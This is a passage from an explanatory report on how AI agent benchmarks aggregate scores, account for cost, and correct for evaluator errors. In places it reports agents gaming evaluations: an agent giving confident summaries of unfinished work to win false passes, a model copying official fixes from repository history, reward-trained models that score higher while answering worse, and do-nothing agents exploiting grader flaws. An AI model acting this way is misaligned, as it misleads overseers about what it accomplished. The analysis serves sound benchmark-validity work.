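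In a large benchmark, the difference can be small. Pooling all of ClawMark's verdicts across the seven models gives a pass rate of 68.4%, while the seven weighted scores average 67.5%. The pooled figure also leaves out the checkers' weights, so not all of the gap comes from pooling. The difference grows when agents do much better or much worse on the tasks with the most points.

Whether to pool points across tasks depends on why some tasks have more points than others. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, make the best case for pooling, though their subject is a training reward. Passing 10 of 20 checks on a hard task and passing 2 of 4 on an easy one both give 50%, but the first probably took much more work. Their reward for every task is the number of checks passed divided by 20, so the two runs get 0.5 and 0.1.

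Pooling the checks works here because they gave harder tasks more checks and tried to make each check stand for a similar amount of work, which they say holds only approximately. In most benchmarks, the number of checks may just as well reflect how thorough the task's author was, and pooling then gives extra weight to the most thorough authors' tasks. Averaging the task scores seems like the safer default, although it assumes that every task matters equally, which is also rarely true.

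### KNOWS: four ways to count one run

The same issue comes up inside a single task. Gill and colleagues divide each KNOWS task into checkpoints and each checkpoint into steps, where a step is a single check. One task is to make a slide deck on the history of video games for 12-year-olds. Its four checkpoints are the title slide (6 steps), the content slides (8), the summary slide (4) and the visuals (4).

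Suppose an agent gets the title and summary slides completely right, but passes only 2 of the 8 steps for the content slides and 3 of the 4 for the visuals. The four KNOWS metrics would be:

| Metric | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 1 only if all 22 steps pass | 0% |
| Average successful checkpoints | 2 of 4 checkpoints fully correct | 50% |
| Average checkpoint fraction | (6/6 + 2/8 + 4/4 + 3/4) / 4 | 75% |
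| Step fraction | 15 of 22 steps | 68% |

The unit of counting creates weights even though nobody assigned any here. Under step fraction, each step is worth 1/22 of the task, or 4.5%, so the content slides count twice as much as the summary slide because they have twice as many steps. Under average checkpoint fraction, the four checkpoints count equally, so a step is worth 6.3% on the summary slide and 3.1% on the content slides. Under average successful checkpoints, a step adds to the score only if every other step in its checkpoint is also right.

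On the real tasks, Comet scored 2.7%, 35.4%, 70.0% and 64.7%, in the order of the table. All seven set-ups scored lower on step fraction than on average checkpoint fraction, so they tended to do worse on checkpoints with more steps, which isn't visible in either number alone.

The average successful checkpoints metric is a reasonable compromise between full completion and plain partial credit. The slide deck that Gill and colleagues called unusable had a step fraction of 59%, but only 14% of its checkpoints were fully correct. At least in that case, the stricter metric was closer to what a person would think of the deck.

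### Who sets the weights, and what is a point?

TheAgentCompany assigns points to each checkpoint according to how much it matters to the task. Someone who hadn't written the tasks checked that the points were consistent across the benchmark. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes the criteria and chooses their weights, guided by categories such as "essential" and "optional".

Equal weights have the same problem. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), a test of medical answers, gives each of *n* criteria 100/*n* points. A criterion is worth 14.3 points in a list of seven and 5 in a list of twenty, however important it is.

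Some benchmarks first divide the score between groups of requirements. In its multi-turn tasks, *Bank-World* (2026) gives half the score to checks by ordinary programs and half to a weighted rubric, provided the run meets every mandatory requirement. If a task had two program checks and twenty equally weighted rubric items, each check would be worth 25% of the score and each item 2.5%.

Designers can also use weights to discourage dangerous behaviour. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, puts the largest weights on safety checks so that an agent can't make up for an unsafe action by completing lots of routine errands. But if an agent loses 30% of the points for leaking someone's personal information and does everything else correctly, it still scores 70%.

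A point is meant to measure importance in TheAgentCompany, but for Yang and colleagues it is closer to an amount of work. These can be quite different. Opening the two input files in the Net Worth Snapshot is necessary work, but a client wouldn't pay anything for it. So a point share of 48.3% doesn't mean that the agent did 48.3% of the work, or that the result is worth 48.3% of a finished one.

### Easy points

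The most common complaint about partial credit is that easy checks inflate the score. MBABench-2.0 is an extreme example. Agents build financial spreadsheets from scratch, and evaluators check each one against 105 to 126 criteria from a list of 129. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent could return the input workbook unchanged and generally score around 50%, because the workbook already meets many criteria for layout and formatting.

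An untouched workbook already scores about 50, so differences between agents show up only in the top half of the scale. Claude Code with Fable 5.1 averaged 90.1 at its highest reasoning effort and 86.9 at its lowest. If an untouched workbook counted as 0 and a perfect one as 100, those scores would be about 80 and 74, and the gap would double.

Poeltl and colleagues tried to deal with this by giving only 35% of the normal weight to nine criteria that an agent can mostly meet by keeping what was already there. The untouched workbook still gets about half marks, so the discount isn't enough. Hu and colleagues have a cleaner solution, which is to require that their progress measure give zero to a workspace the agent hasn't touched. A benchmark could get much the same effect by scoring the starting files and subtracting that score from the agent's.

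Easy points do more harm when developers train on them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained small models to answer medical questions, with a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. A reminder to drink water could add as much to the reward as the correct decision about whether someone needs emergency care, though it is much easier to write. The smaller model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of criteria used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria written by physicians. The answers also became four times as long. Shortening them recovered almost none of the loss. Grouping the same criteria, and giving credit for a group only if every criterion in it was met, recovered about a third.

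These were chat models, not agents, and the risk is lower for a benchmark that nobody trains on. But the experiment shows that a weighted sum can reward the wrong behaviour even if every criterion in it is sensible.

### Splitting a requirement

The other complaint is that the weights depend on how finely the author happened to divide the task. Suppose a task has four requirements worth one point each, and the author splits one of them into three parts, also worth a point each. That requirement's share of the task goes from 25% to 50%. For the same work, an agent that fails all three parts and nothing else now scores 50% instead of 75%, while an agent that fails only one of the other requirements scores 83% instead of 75%.

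Full completion doesn't have this problem, as long as passing all three pieces is the same as passing the original requirement.

One remedy is to write better lists. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has a language model merge several draft checklists, with instructions to remove duplicates and not to split items too far. A more reliable remedy is to fix the weight of each category in advance, as Poeltl and colleagues do. Splitting a formatting criterion then redistributes weight within formatting but doesn't change the category's total weight.

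Weighting the criteria makes a big difference in MBABench-2.0. Finance experts gave the 3 accuracy criteria 19% of the total weight and the 36 formatting criteria 9.5%. If all 129 criteria counted equally, accuracy would get 2% and formatting 28%. Within a category, the experts' four levels of importance have base weights of 12, 5, 2 and 1, so one criterion at the top level outweighs five at the third. This is much better than letting the number of criteria in a category determine its weight. But the weights are still judgment calls, and other experts would presumably have chosen different ones.

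TheAgentCompany's extra credit for completion partly addresses both complaints, because an agent that doesn't finish a task can earn at most just under half of its credit, however easy or finely split the checkpoints are. The bonus doesn't change the checkpoints' relative weights, so agents that finish no tasks rank exactly as they would without it.

The bonus also doesn't guarantee that an agent that finishes some tasks will outscore one that finishes none. Suppose one agent completes 40% of its tasks and gets no points on the rest, while another earns 90% of the points on every task but completes none. The first gets a partial score of 40% and the second gets 45%.

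## The case for reporting cost and steps beside success

Under both full-completion and partial-credit scoring, an agent that solves a task in one model call gets the same score as one that needs a thousand. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argue that benchmarks should control for cost even if nobody cares about the money, because developers can raise accuracy by calling the model repeatedly.

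Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving each task and can tell from a set of tests whether it succeeded. If it tries up to five times and stops at the first success, its success rate rises to 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%, at 2.8 times the cost, even though the model hasn't improved. The success rate of AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, rose from almost 0% to over 15% with 1,000 retries, and to over 30% with a million.

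### The cost-accuracy frontier

Kapoor and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with example tests. They compared three elaborate agents with much simpler strategies. LDB debugs its code step by step, Reflexion writes down what went wrong before trying again, and LATS searches through alternative solutions. One of the simpler strategies, "warming", calls the model up to five times until the example tests pass, with a little more randomness each time. Another, "escalation", starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones if the tests fail.

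These are some of the results, averaged over five runs, with the total cost for all 164 problems. The models are long out of date.

| Agent | Accuracy | Cost | On the frontier? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, one call | 73.9% | $0.05 | Yes |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 | Yes |
| LDB with GPT-3.5 | 80.2% | $0.63 | No, escalation is cheaper and better |
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | $1.93 | No, a mix of two agents is better |
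| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 | Yes |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 | No, warming is cheaper and better |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 | Only if 0.1 points matter |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 | No, warming is cheaper and better |

An agent is on the cost-accuracy frontier if no other agent, or mix of agents, does at least as well for less money. A single call to GPT-4 isn't on the frontier because a mix does better. Sending 24% of the problems to escalation and 76% to warming would cost the same $1.93 and get about 91.2% right.

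LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and was less accurate. LDB with GPT-4 scored 0.1 points higher than warming, a gap of less than one problem, and Kapoor and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. They conclude that nobody had shown that planning, reflection and debugging caused the gains on HumanEval, though such methods might still help on harder tasks.

As with Pass@8, retrying helps this much only when there is a reliable way to check the answers, so the argument is strongest for programming benchmarks.

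Much of the same team later built a public leaderboard around the cost-accuracy frontier. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) covers 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one benchmark. On one set of web-browsing tasks, two agents differed by two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $171 and the other $1,577.

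The frontier also gives the price of each improvement. The leaderboard's page for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, marks three agents as being on it. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash (24% for $4.72), Claude Haiku 4.5 (44% for $65.31) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (72% for $463.90). Moving from the first to the second solves ten more tasks at about $6 each, and moving from the second to the third solves 14 more at about $28 each. A buyer can then decide whether another solved task is worth $28. (At the bottom of the same page, an agent using o3 spent $585.71 and solved nothing.)

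With so few tasks, though, some of these improvements may be luck. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) reanalysed the leaderboard's records for seven benchmarks and found that 27 of the 35 improvements between neighbours on the frontiers weren't statistically significant. On 48 SWE-bench tasks, a $34.16 run scored 14.6 points below the $170.78 leader, but that difference wasn't significant either.

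With 48 tasks, the gap between two agents must be at least 6/48, or 12.5 points, to be significant at the 5% level. If the agents disagree on *m* tasks and the same agent wins all of them, the test's p-value is 2 × (½)ᵐ, which first drops below 5% at *m* = 6. The gap has to be larger when each agent wins some of these tasks. If the gap is too small to be significant, 48 tasks are too few to tell whether the cheaper agent is as good.

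*SWE-Effi* (Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues, 2025) combines success and cost in one score. It plots the share of tasks an agent solves within each budget, up to a cap, and measures the area under the curve. With a cap of $1 per task, a task solved for 20 cents earns 80% of the credit, and one solved for 90 cents earns 10%. The paper calculates similar scores for tokens and two kinds of computing time, and the best agent depends on which resource is scarce. Agentless, a coding agent that follows a fixed sequence of stages, had the best token score, while AutoCodeRover had the best scores for both kinds of time.

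A failed task gets zero under these scores, whether it cost one cent or the whole dollar, so readers need the costs themselves to know how much was spent on failures.

### What goes into a cost or a step count

Cost per run is the average cost across all runs. TheAgentCompany's token-cost formula leaves out the discount for cached text, which is text the model has already read. This omission matters a lot for agents, because most of them resend the whole history with every call. If each call adds 1,000 tokens, a 10-call run sends 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 prompt tokens, and a 20-call run sends 210,000, almost four times as many. Most of the prompt tokens in both runs are repeats.

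Srinivasan and Menzies use a formula that allows for caching:

cost = (*I* − *R* − *W*) × *p*ᵢ + *R* × *p*ᵣ + *W* × *p*_w + *O* × *p*ₒ

Here *I* is all the input tokens, *R* the ones read from the cache, *W* the ones written to it, and *O* the output tokens, each with its own price. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) priced the same coding runs with and without a 90% discount on cached input. For agents using ordinary command-line tools, the discount cut the cost of a completed run from about 9.3 cents to 2.9 cents, so ignoring the cache made those runs look about three times as expensive. The cached share of the input ranged from 77% to 98% depending on the harness, so the error differs between agents.

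Accounting mistakes can be larger still. For one run, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard published a cost of $489.29, but Srinivasan and Menzies calculated $41.76 from the token logs. The leaderboard's software had apparently counted the cached tokens twice. Such errors were rare, and for the median run the two figures matched.

Definitions of a step also vary, and not only between TheAgentCompany and Milsom. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) counts the agent's thought, its action and the result as three separate steps, whereas earlier work counted them together as one iteration. A run of 30 steps under that definition could be ten iterations under the earlier one.

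Within one benchmark, a step count is more informative if the reader knows how many steps the task needs. *DetourBench* (2026) calculates the exact minimum. One of its tasks needs 15 actions, and all five models solved it every time, but their averages ranged from 17.0 to 21.7 actions.

The number of steps an agent takes doesn't always reflect how much work or thinking it does. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models at different settings for reasoning effort. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it made 21.5 calls per task with reasoning switched off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

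### Cheap because it gave up

A low cost per run can mean that an agent works efficiently or that it doesn't do the work. An agent that stops immediately has the lowest cost and the fewest steps.

In TheAgentCompany, GPT-4o averaged 14.6 steps and $1.3 per run, compared with 27.2 steps and $4.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GPT-4o finished only 8.6% of the tasks, while Gemini finished 30.3%. Xu and colleagues looked through the runs and had the impression that GPT-4o was better at giving up early on tasks it couldn't do. Giving up early saves money on hopeless attempts, but it also means that some of GPT-4o's lower cost came from work it never did.

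Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, averaged 39.9 steps, partly because it got stuck in loops or wandered around the simulated company, but its tokens were so cheap that a run cost only $0.6. It was the least efficient of the three by steps but the most efficient by cost.

With newer agents, too, lower token use doesn't always mean greater efficiency. In *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark of server faults, an agent called Stratus used fewer tokens when the benchmark added background noise to the system, because it often ran out of time before it could finish.

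### Which runs to average

Averaging cost over only the successful runs can keep abandoned runs from making an agent look cheap. Alier Forment and colleagues do this because the cost of completing a job is undefined if the agent didn't complete it. They report the money spent on failures separately, which mattered in their comparison of command-line tools with the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside services. Three of 19 runs failed with each, but the failures accounted for 2.2% of spending with the command line and 12.9% with the protocol.

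Averaging token use over successful runs alone favours agents that use many more tokens when they fail. Fan and colleagues found that SWE-agent, running on GPT-4o mini, used an average of 8.9 million tokens per failure and 1.9 million per success. Agentless, which follows fixed stages, used about 58,000 per failure and 54,000 per success with the same model. Leaving out failures would hide most of SWE-agent's token use but hardly change the figure for Agentless.

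Failed attempts cost more partly because the tasks are harder. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) found that failing attempts produced more output than passing ones at the same stage, but notes that a harder situation could cause both the failure and the extra output. Srinivasan and Menzies found that the 20 SWE-bench tasks agents failed most often cost $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for medium-difficulty tasks.

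A second problem with averaging over successes is that each agent's average covers a different set of tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. Agent A spends $1 on every task, solving the easy ones and giving up on the hard ones. Agent B solves each easy task for $0.80, solves 40 of the hard ones for $4 each, and fails the other 10 after spending $6 on each.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
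| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks solved | 50 | 90 |
| Average cost, all runs | $1.00 | $2.60 |
| Average cost, successful runs | $1.00 | $2.22 |
| Total cost / tasks solved | $2.00 | $2.89 |
| Average cost on the 50 tasks both solved | $1.00 | $0.80 |

Agent B costs less than agent A on every task that both solve, but it looks more expensive on the other three cost figures because it also completes 40 hard tasks that A abandons.

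Sun and colleagues avoid this by comparing costs only on tasks that a model solved at every effort setting. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on such tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder software benchmark, rose from 27 cents to $1.24 as effort increased. This compares spending fairly, but only on tasks easy enough to solve at the lowest setting, so it can't show whether the extra effort is worthwhile on harder ones.

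### Cost per solved task

Dividing the total cost by the number of solved tasks charges the agent for its failures as well:

cost per solved task = total cost / tasks solved = cost per run / success rate

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, derive the same ratio for a single problem. If each attempt costs *C* and succeeds independently with probability *p*, it takes 1/*p* attempts on average to get a success, so the expected cost is *C*/*p*. It is infinite if the model never succeeds. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) splits this into the cost of the successful run and the cost of the failures that come before it:

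cost per success = cost of a pass + ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × cost of a failure

If an agent succeeds on 30% of attempts, and a successful attempt costs $1 and a failed one $2, the expected cost per success is 1 + (0.7 / 0.3) × 2, or about $5.67. Failed attempts account for about $4.67 of that.

Xu and colleagues published enough data to calculate cost per solved task for the three models discussed above. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures are historical.

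| Model | Success rate | Steps per run | Cost per run | Cost per solved task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 27.2 | $4.2 | $13.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.4% | 39.9 | $0.6 | $5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 8.6% | 14.6 | $1.3 | $15.1 |

The models rank in a different order in each of the four columns. GPT-4o costs much less than Gemini 2.5 Pro per run but more per solved task. The $4.2 for Gemini is the average over all its runs, most of which didn't complete the task, although Xu and colleagues describe it as what Gemini needs "to complete each task".

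Cost per run can also make an improvement look wasteful. *RegHarness* (2026) adds checks to a robot-control agent while it works. With the agent's original set of skills, the checks raised the cost per run from 1.51 to 2.25 yuan, but the cost per success stayed at about 3.8 yuan because more runs succeeded.

However, cost per solved task can understate what it costs to get particular tasks done. Suppose an agent charges $1 per attempt and has a 90% chance of solving one task and a 10% chance of solving another. One attempt at each costs $2 and solves one task on average, so the benchmark would report $2 per solved task. Someone who needs both tasks done has to keep retrying, and pays on average $1/0.9 + $1/0.1 = $11.11, or $5.56 per task. If the agent can't solve the second task at all, retrying won't help. Erol and colleagues deal with this by including a human expert as an alternative,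 which caps the cost of each problem at the expert's fee.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of having a person check which runs succeeded. If checking each result costs $5, Gemini 2.0 Flash costs (0.6 + 5) / 0.114 = $49 per solved task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro costs (4.2 + 5) / 0.303 = $30. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the more accurate model, becomes cheaper per solved task once a check costs more than about $1.57. At a normal salary, that pays for a few minutes of work, so for office tasks the success rate probably matters more than the price of tokens.

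False passes make an agent look cheaper as well as better. Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 20 of the 175 tasks for a total of about $105, or about $5.3 per task passed. If five of those passes were false, it solved only 15 tasks, at about $7 each. The effect is largest for agents with few successes, because each false pass is a larger share of their passes.

Sun and colleagues found a related problem in SWE-Bench Pro, where the project's history could contain the official fix. At its extra-high effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 75% of the tasks. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate dropped from 77.3% to 59.1%. The copied fixes worked, so the passes weren't strictly false, but they overstated the model's ability to solve problems. At the same cost per run, this drop would raise the cost per solved task by 31%.

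### Changing prices and harmful failures

Dollar figures go out of date quickly. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release, so a run that would have cost $100 before the cut would cost $20 after it. Srinivasan and Menzies found 16 o3 runs on the leaderboard that still had the old prices. Researchers comparing designs don't want the result to depend on a provider's price list.

Kapoor and colleagues (2024) accept this for research on models, but argue that a buyer needs current prices precisely because they change. They propose publishing the input and output token counts beside the dollar cost, so that anyone can recalculate it. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard lets readers enter their own token prices. Because caching affects the bill so much, a benchmark should publish the number of cached tokens too.

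Token counts can't simply replace dollars. When the leaderboard's paper came out, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and 10 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues measured tokens, but in only one when they measured dollars. Many leaderboards still don't give readers enough information to compare agents on either measure. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used set of command-line tasks, lacked the details needed to track the cost of each run.

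More seriously, none of these measures include the damage an agent does. On a typical web benchmark, an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks the user's credit card details both score zero, and the second may well have used fewer tokens. In the leaderboard's logs, Kapoor and colleagues found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card.

Putting a price on such failures and adding it to the cost would again require choosing weights, with much more at stake. It seems better to report harmful failures in their own column, next to success, cost per run, tokens and steps. The evaluator still has to check for them, since a benchmark that checks only whether the flight was booked won't detect that the agent charged the wrong person's card.

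## The case for checking the evaluators before comparing scores

Every metric discussed so far is calculated from the evaluators' verdicts without checking them, and no aggregation rule can correct a wrong verdict. Some researchers therefore argue that benchmark designers should measure how often their evaluators are wrong before anyone compares scores.

### How wrong verdicts change a score

Suppose an agent meets a share *p* of its requirements. Let *s* be the chance that the evaluator passes a requirement the agent met, and *f* the chance that it passes one the agent didn't meet. The false-fail rate is then 1 − *s*, and the false-pass rate is *f*. On average, the benchmark reports

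observed share = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

With *p* = 60%, *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.10, the observed share is 57% + 4% = 61%. The two kinds of error nearly cancel only because this agent's *p* is close to the level at which they cancel exactly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give that level as *f* / (*f* + 1 − *s*), which is 67% here. This evaluator overstates the scores of agents below that level and understates the scores of agents above it.

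If the error rates are the same for two agents, subtracting one observed share from the other gives

observed gap = true gap × (*s* − *f*)

So the agents stay in the right order as long as *s* is larger than *f*, but the gap between their scores shrinks. A true gap of 10 points becomes 8.5 points with the evaluator above, and 4 points with one that has *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.4. The random variation in the scores doesn't shrink to match, so detecting the same difference with the second evaluator would take roughly six times as many tasks as with a perfect one.

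If an evaluator's error rate differs between agents, the worse agent can rank higher. For example, agent B might end each run with a confident summary of work it hasn't done, and the evaluator might rely on that summary.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements met (*p*) | 60% | 55% |
| Chance that a met requirement passes (*s*) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance that an unmet requirement passes (*f*) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
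| Correct passes | 57.0% | 52.3% |
| False passes | 4.0% | 13.5% |
| Observed share | 61.0% | 65.8% |

B is actually 5 points worse than A, but it scores almost 5 points higher. A smaller difference in false passes would also put B ahead, since B overtakes A once its false-pass rate goes above about 19%.

Real judges' error rates do differ between the models they judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured *s* − *f* separately for two small models answering exam questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, *s* − *f* on biology questions was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. On maths questions, the two models' true accuracies were 0.3 points apart, but the judge's raw verdicts put the less accurate model 4.6 points ahead.

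The verdicts alone don't show how often the evaluator is wrong. An observed share of 61% could come from agent A and its evaluator, or from an agent that met only 42% of its requirements and an evaluator that passes a third of the unmet ones. The observed share gives one equation with three unknowns, the true share and the evaluator's two error rates, so adding up the same passes and fails differently can't determine which case is real.

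### Errors under full completion and repeated runs

Under full completion, a single false fail is enough to make a finished task count as unfinished. If a task has *k* requirements and the evaluator's mistakes are independent, a finished task counts as finished with probability *s*ᵏ, where *s* is the probability that the evaluator passes a met requirement. With *s* = 0.98 and ten requirements, 82% of finished tasks would count (0.98¹⁰). With 60 requirements, as in a typical Harvey task, only 30% would. To count 90% of finished tasks with 60 requirements, the evaluator could fail no more than about one met requirement in 570.

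The loss is smaller if the mistakes cluster, for example when the evaluator can't open a file and marks every requirement in it as unmet. With ten requirements, the share counted can range from 80% to 98%.

Full completion protects against false passes when an agent misses several requirements, because the evaluator has to be wrong about all of them. It protects less well against near misses. The table shows how an evaluator with *s* = 0.98 and *f* = 0.05, whose mistakes are independent, affects each metric. The last three rows are for tasks with a single requirement.

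| Metric and agent | True value | Reported value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Point share, agent meets 60% of requirements | 60% | 60.8% |
| Full completion, agent meets all ten requirements | 100% | 82% |
| Full completion, agent always misses one of ten | 0% | 4% |
| Pass^8, agent always succeeds | 100% | 85% |
| Pass@8, agent never succeeds | 0% | 34% |
| Cost per solved task, agent solves 5% of runs at $1 each | $20 | $10.36 |

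The same evaluator is nearly harmless for a point share and ruinous for Pass@8.

However, an evaluator's mistakes often repeat across runs. A program with a bug makes the same mistake each time it checks the same output, so running the task eight times adds no new opportunities for error. This makes Pass@8 and Pass^8 less sensitive to the program's errors, but averaging over repeated runs won't remove them.

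### Correcting for known error rates

Someone who knows *s* and *f* can solve the first formula for *p*:

*p* = (observed share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For agent A this gives (0.61 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 60%, and for agent B (0.6575 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 55%, which restores the correct order. Lee and colleagues take the formula from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation. The formula is a limited exception to the claim that aggregation can't repair wrong verdicts. It corrects the average but doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong, and it needs information from outside the benchmark.

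That information comes from people, who label a sample of requirements as met or unmet without relying on the evaluator. The share of met requirements that the evaluator passed is an estimate of *s*, and the share of unmet requirements that it passed is an estimate of *f*. If the sample contains *m*₁ met and *m*₀ unmet requirements, and the benchmark has *n* verdicts with an observed share *o*, the standard error of the corrected share is approximately

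√[ *o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ ] / (*s* − *f*)

For agent A, with 1,000 verdicts and 100 labels of each kind, the 95% margin of error is about 5.4 points either way. It would be 3 points if the evaluator's errors were ignored. Both calculations assume the verdicts are independent, so the margins are too small when requirements belong to the same tasks.

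In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than ten points wide. The judge has *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3 and passes 30% of the answers, so the corrected share is exactly zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. If half of the answers were correct, the same width would take about 640 labels by the formula above. Lee and colleagues also suggest starting with a small pilot sample and then labelling more of whichever kind, met or unmet, adds more to the uncertainty.

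Comparing two agents takes even more labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 labelled verdicts per condition to correct the difference between two conditions of an interactive test. The interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, which is too wide to tell which condition did better.

The correction also assumes that the labelled sample has the same error rates as the benchmark results. Labelling one agent's work and reusing the rates for every other agent can therefore make the comparison worse. Suppose the labels for agents A and B are pooled, giving *f* = 0.20 for both. The corrected shares are then 54.7% for A and 61.0% for B, so the correction widens B's false lead from 4.8 to 6.3 points. Dividing by *s* − *f* magnifies any mistake in the rates, especially when the evaluator is poor. In Fiedler's simulations, shared rates sometimes gave a worse answer than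 the raw verdicts, and on biology questions they produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

An alternative, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels for each agent and uses the judge's verdicts on the remaining work to reduce the uncertainty. It performed better in Fiedler's simulations. Lee and colleagues object that it can be biased if the labelled work has a different mix of successes and failures from the rest. Their own formula can handle this difference as long as *s* and *f* stay the same. With either method, it is safer to have people label some of each agent's work.

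### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Some evaluator errors are large enough to find without statistics. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for agent benchmarks and applies it to ten popular ones. Under the checklist, a benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve a task exactly when it has the ability the task is meant to test. It has outcome validity if the evaluator passes a run exactly when the agent succeeded. Seven of the ten benchmarks had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

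| Benchmark | Fault | Size of the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | On impossible requests, a run passes if the database hasn't changed | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the input numbers but not their shape or memory layout | Share of correct programs overstated by 31 points |
| WebArena | Text matching ignores extra content, and an LLM judge accepts empty answers | Success overstated by 1.4% to 5.2% |
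| CVE-Bench | The evaluator accepts an attack command that never ran | Success overstated by 32.5% |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the evaluators' design | One agent's success understated by 28 points |

On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that does nothing scored 38%, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o, which solved about 35%. The do-nothing agent passes tasks where the database should stay unchanged, such as when a customer asks to change a ticket that can't be changed. Its score is the same under Pass@k and Pass^k for every *k*, because the evaluator wrongly passes it on the same tasks in every run. An agent that prints the whole database scored 40%, because some tasks only require the answer to contain a certain piece of text.

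One WebArena task is to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the LLM judge marked the answer correct.

KernelBench tests programs for graphics chips. Zhu and colleagues had a language model look for flaws in sample programs and write extra tests. They checked those tests by hand, then ran them on programs that had already passed.

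Small scoring errors can also change rankings. The tests in SWE-bench Verified accepted some incorrect repairs. This raised agents' scores by only about 2%, but by one count it made 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard wrong.

Zhu and colleagues fixed CVE-Bench, in which agents attack vulnerable websites. One attack makes a database pause with a SLEEP command and measures the delay. The evaluator had only looked for the word SLEEP in the database log, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query. Zhu and colleagues also stopped agents from contacting a server directly instead of making the website do it, as the task required, and success rates fell by 10%. They document no repairs to τ-bench, KernelBench or WebArena, and warn that later versions may give different results.

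The website for *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* gives each benchmark a score for the items it satisfies. τ-bench gets 100 for task validity, although the paper uses the do-nothing agent as an example of poor task validity. The two kinds of validity are evidently hard to separate. The scores also have the weakness of any share of equally weighted points, because a flaw that lets an idle agent beat a real one counts the same as a missing plan for updates. τ-bench has the first of these flaws and still ranks fourth out of ten.

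The individual items are more useful than the totals. One item is whether the designers reported the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. The designers of nine of the ten benchmarks hadn't. Testing such an agent takes almost no effort and would have exposed the fault in τ-bench immediately.

### Four evaluators on tau2-bench

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares four evaluators on the same runs of tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agents handle customer requests for an airline or a shop and must follow a written policy when they change the database. Two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, each attempted 90 tasks three times under each of four settings of added safeguards, for a total of 2,160 runs.

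Native scoring, the benchmark's own evaluator, compares the final database and the agent's actions with a reference. The LLM judge, also GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the tool calls but has neither the reference nor the policy. Many companies evaluate their own agents this way because real customers' requests don't come with reference answers. The third evaluator is the same judge with the policy included. The fourth, which Im calls the boundary evaluator, is a simple rule that checks whether the agent changed the database when the task required it and left it unchanged otherwise.

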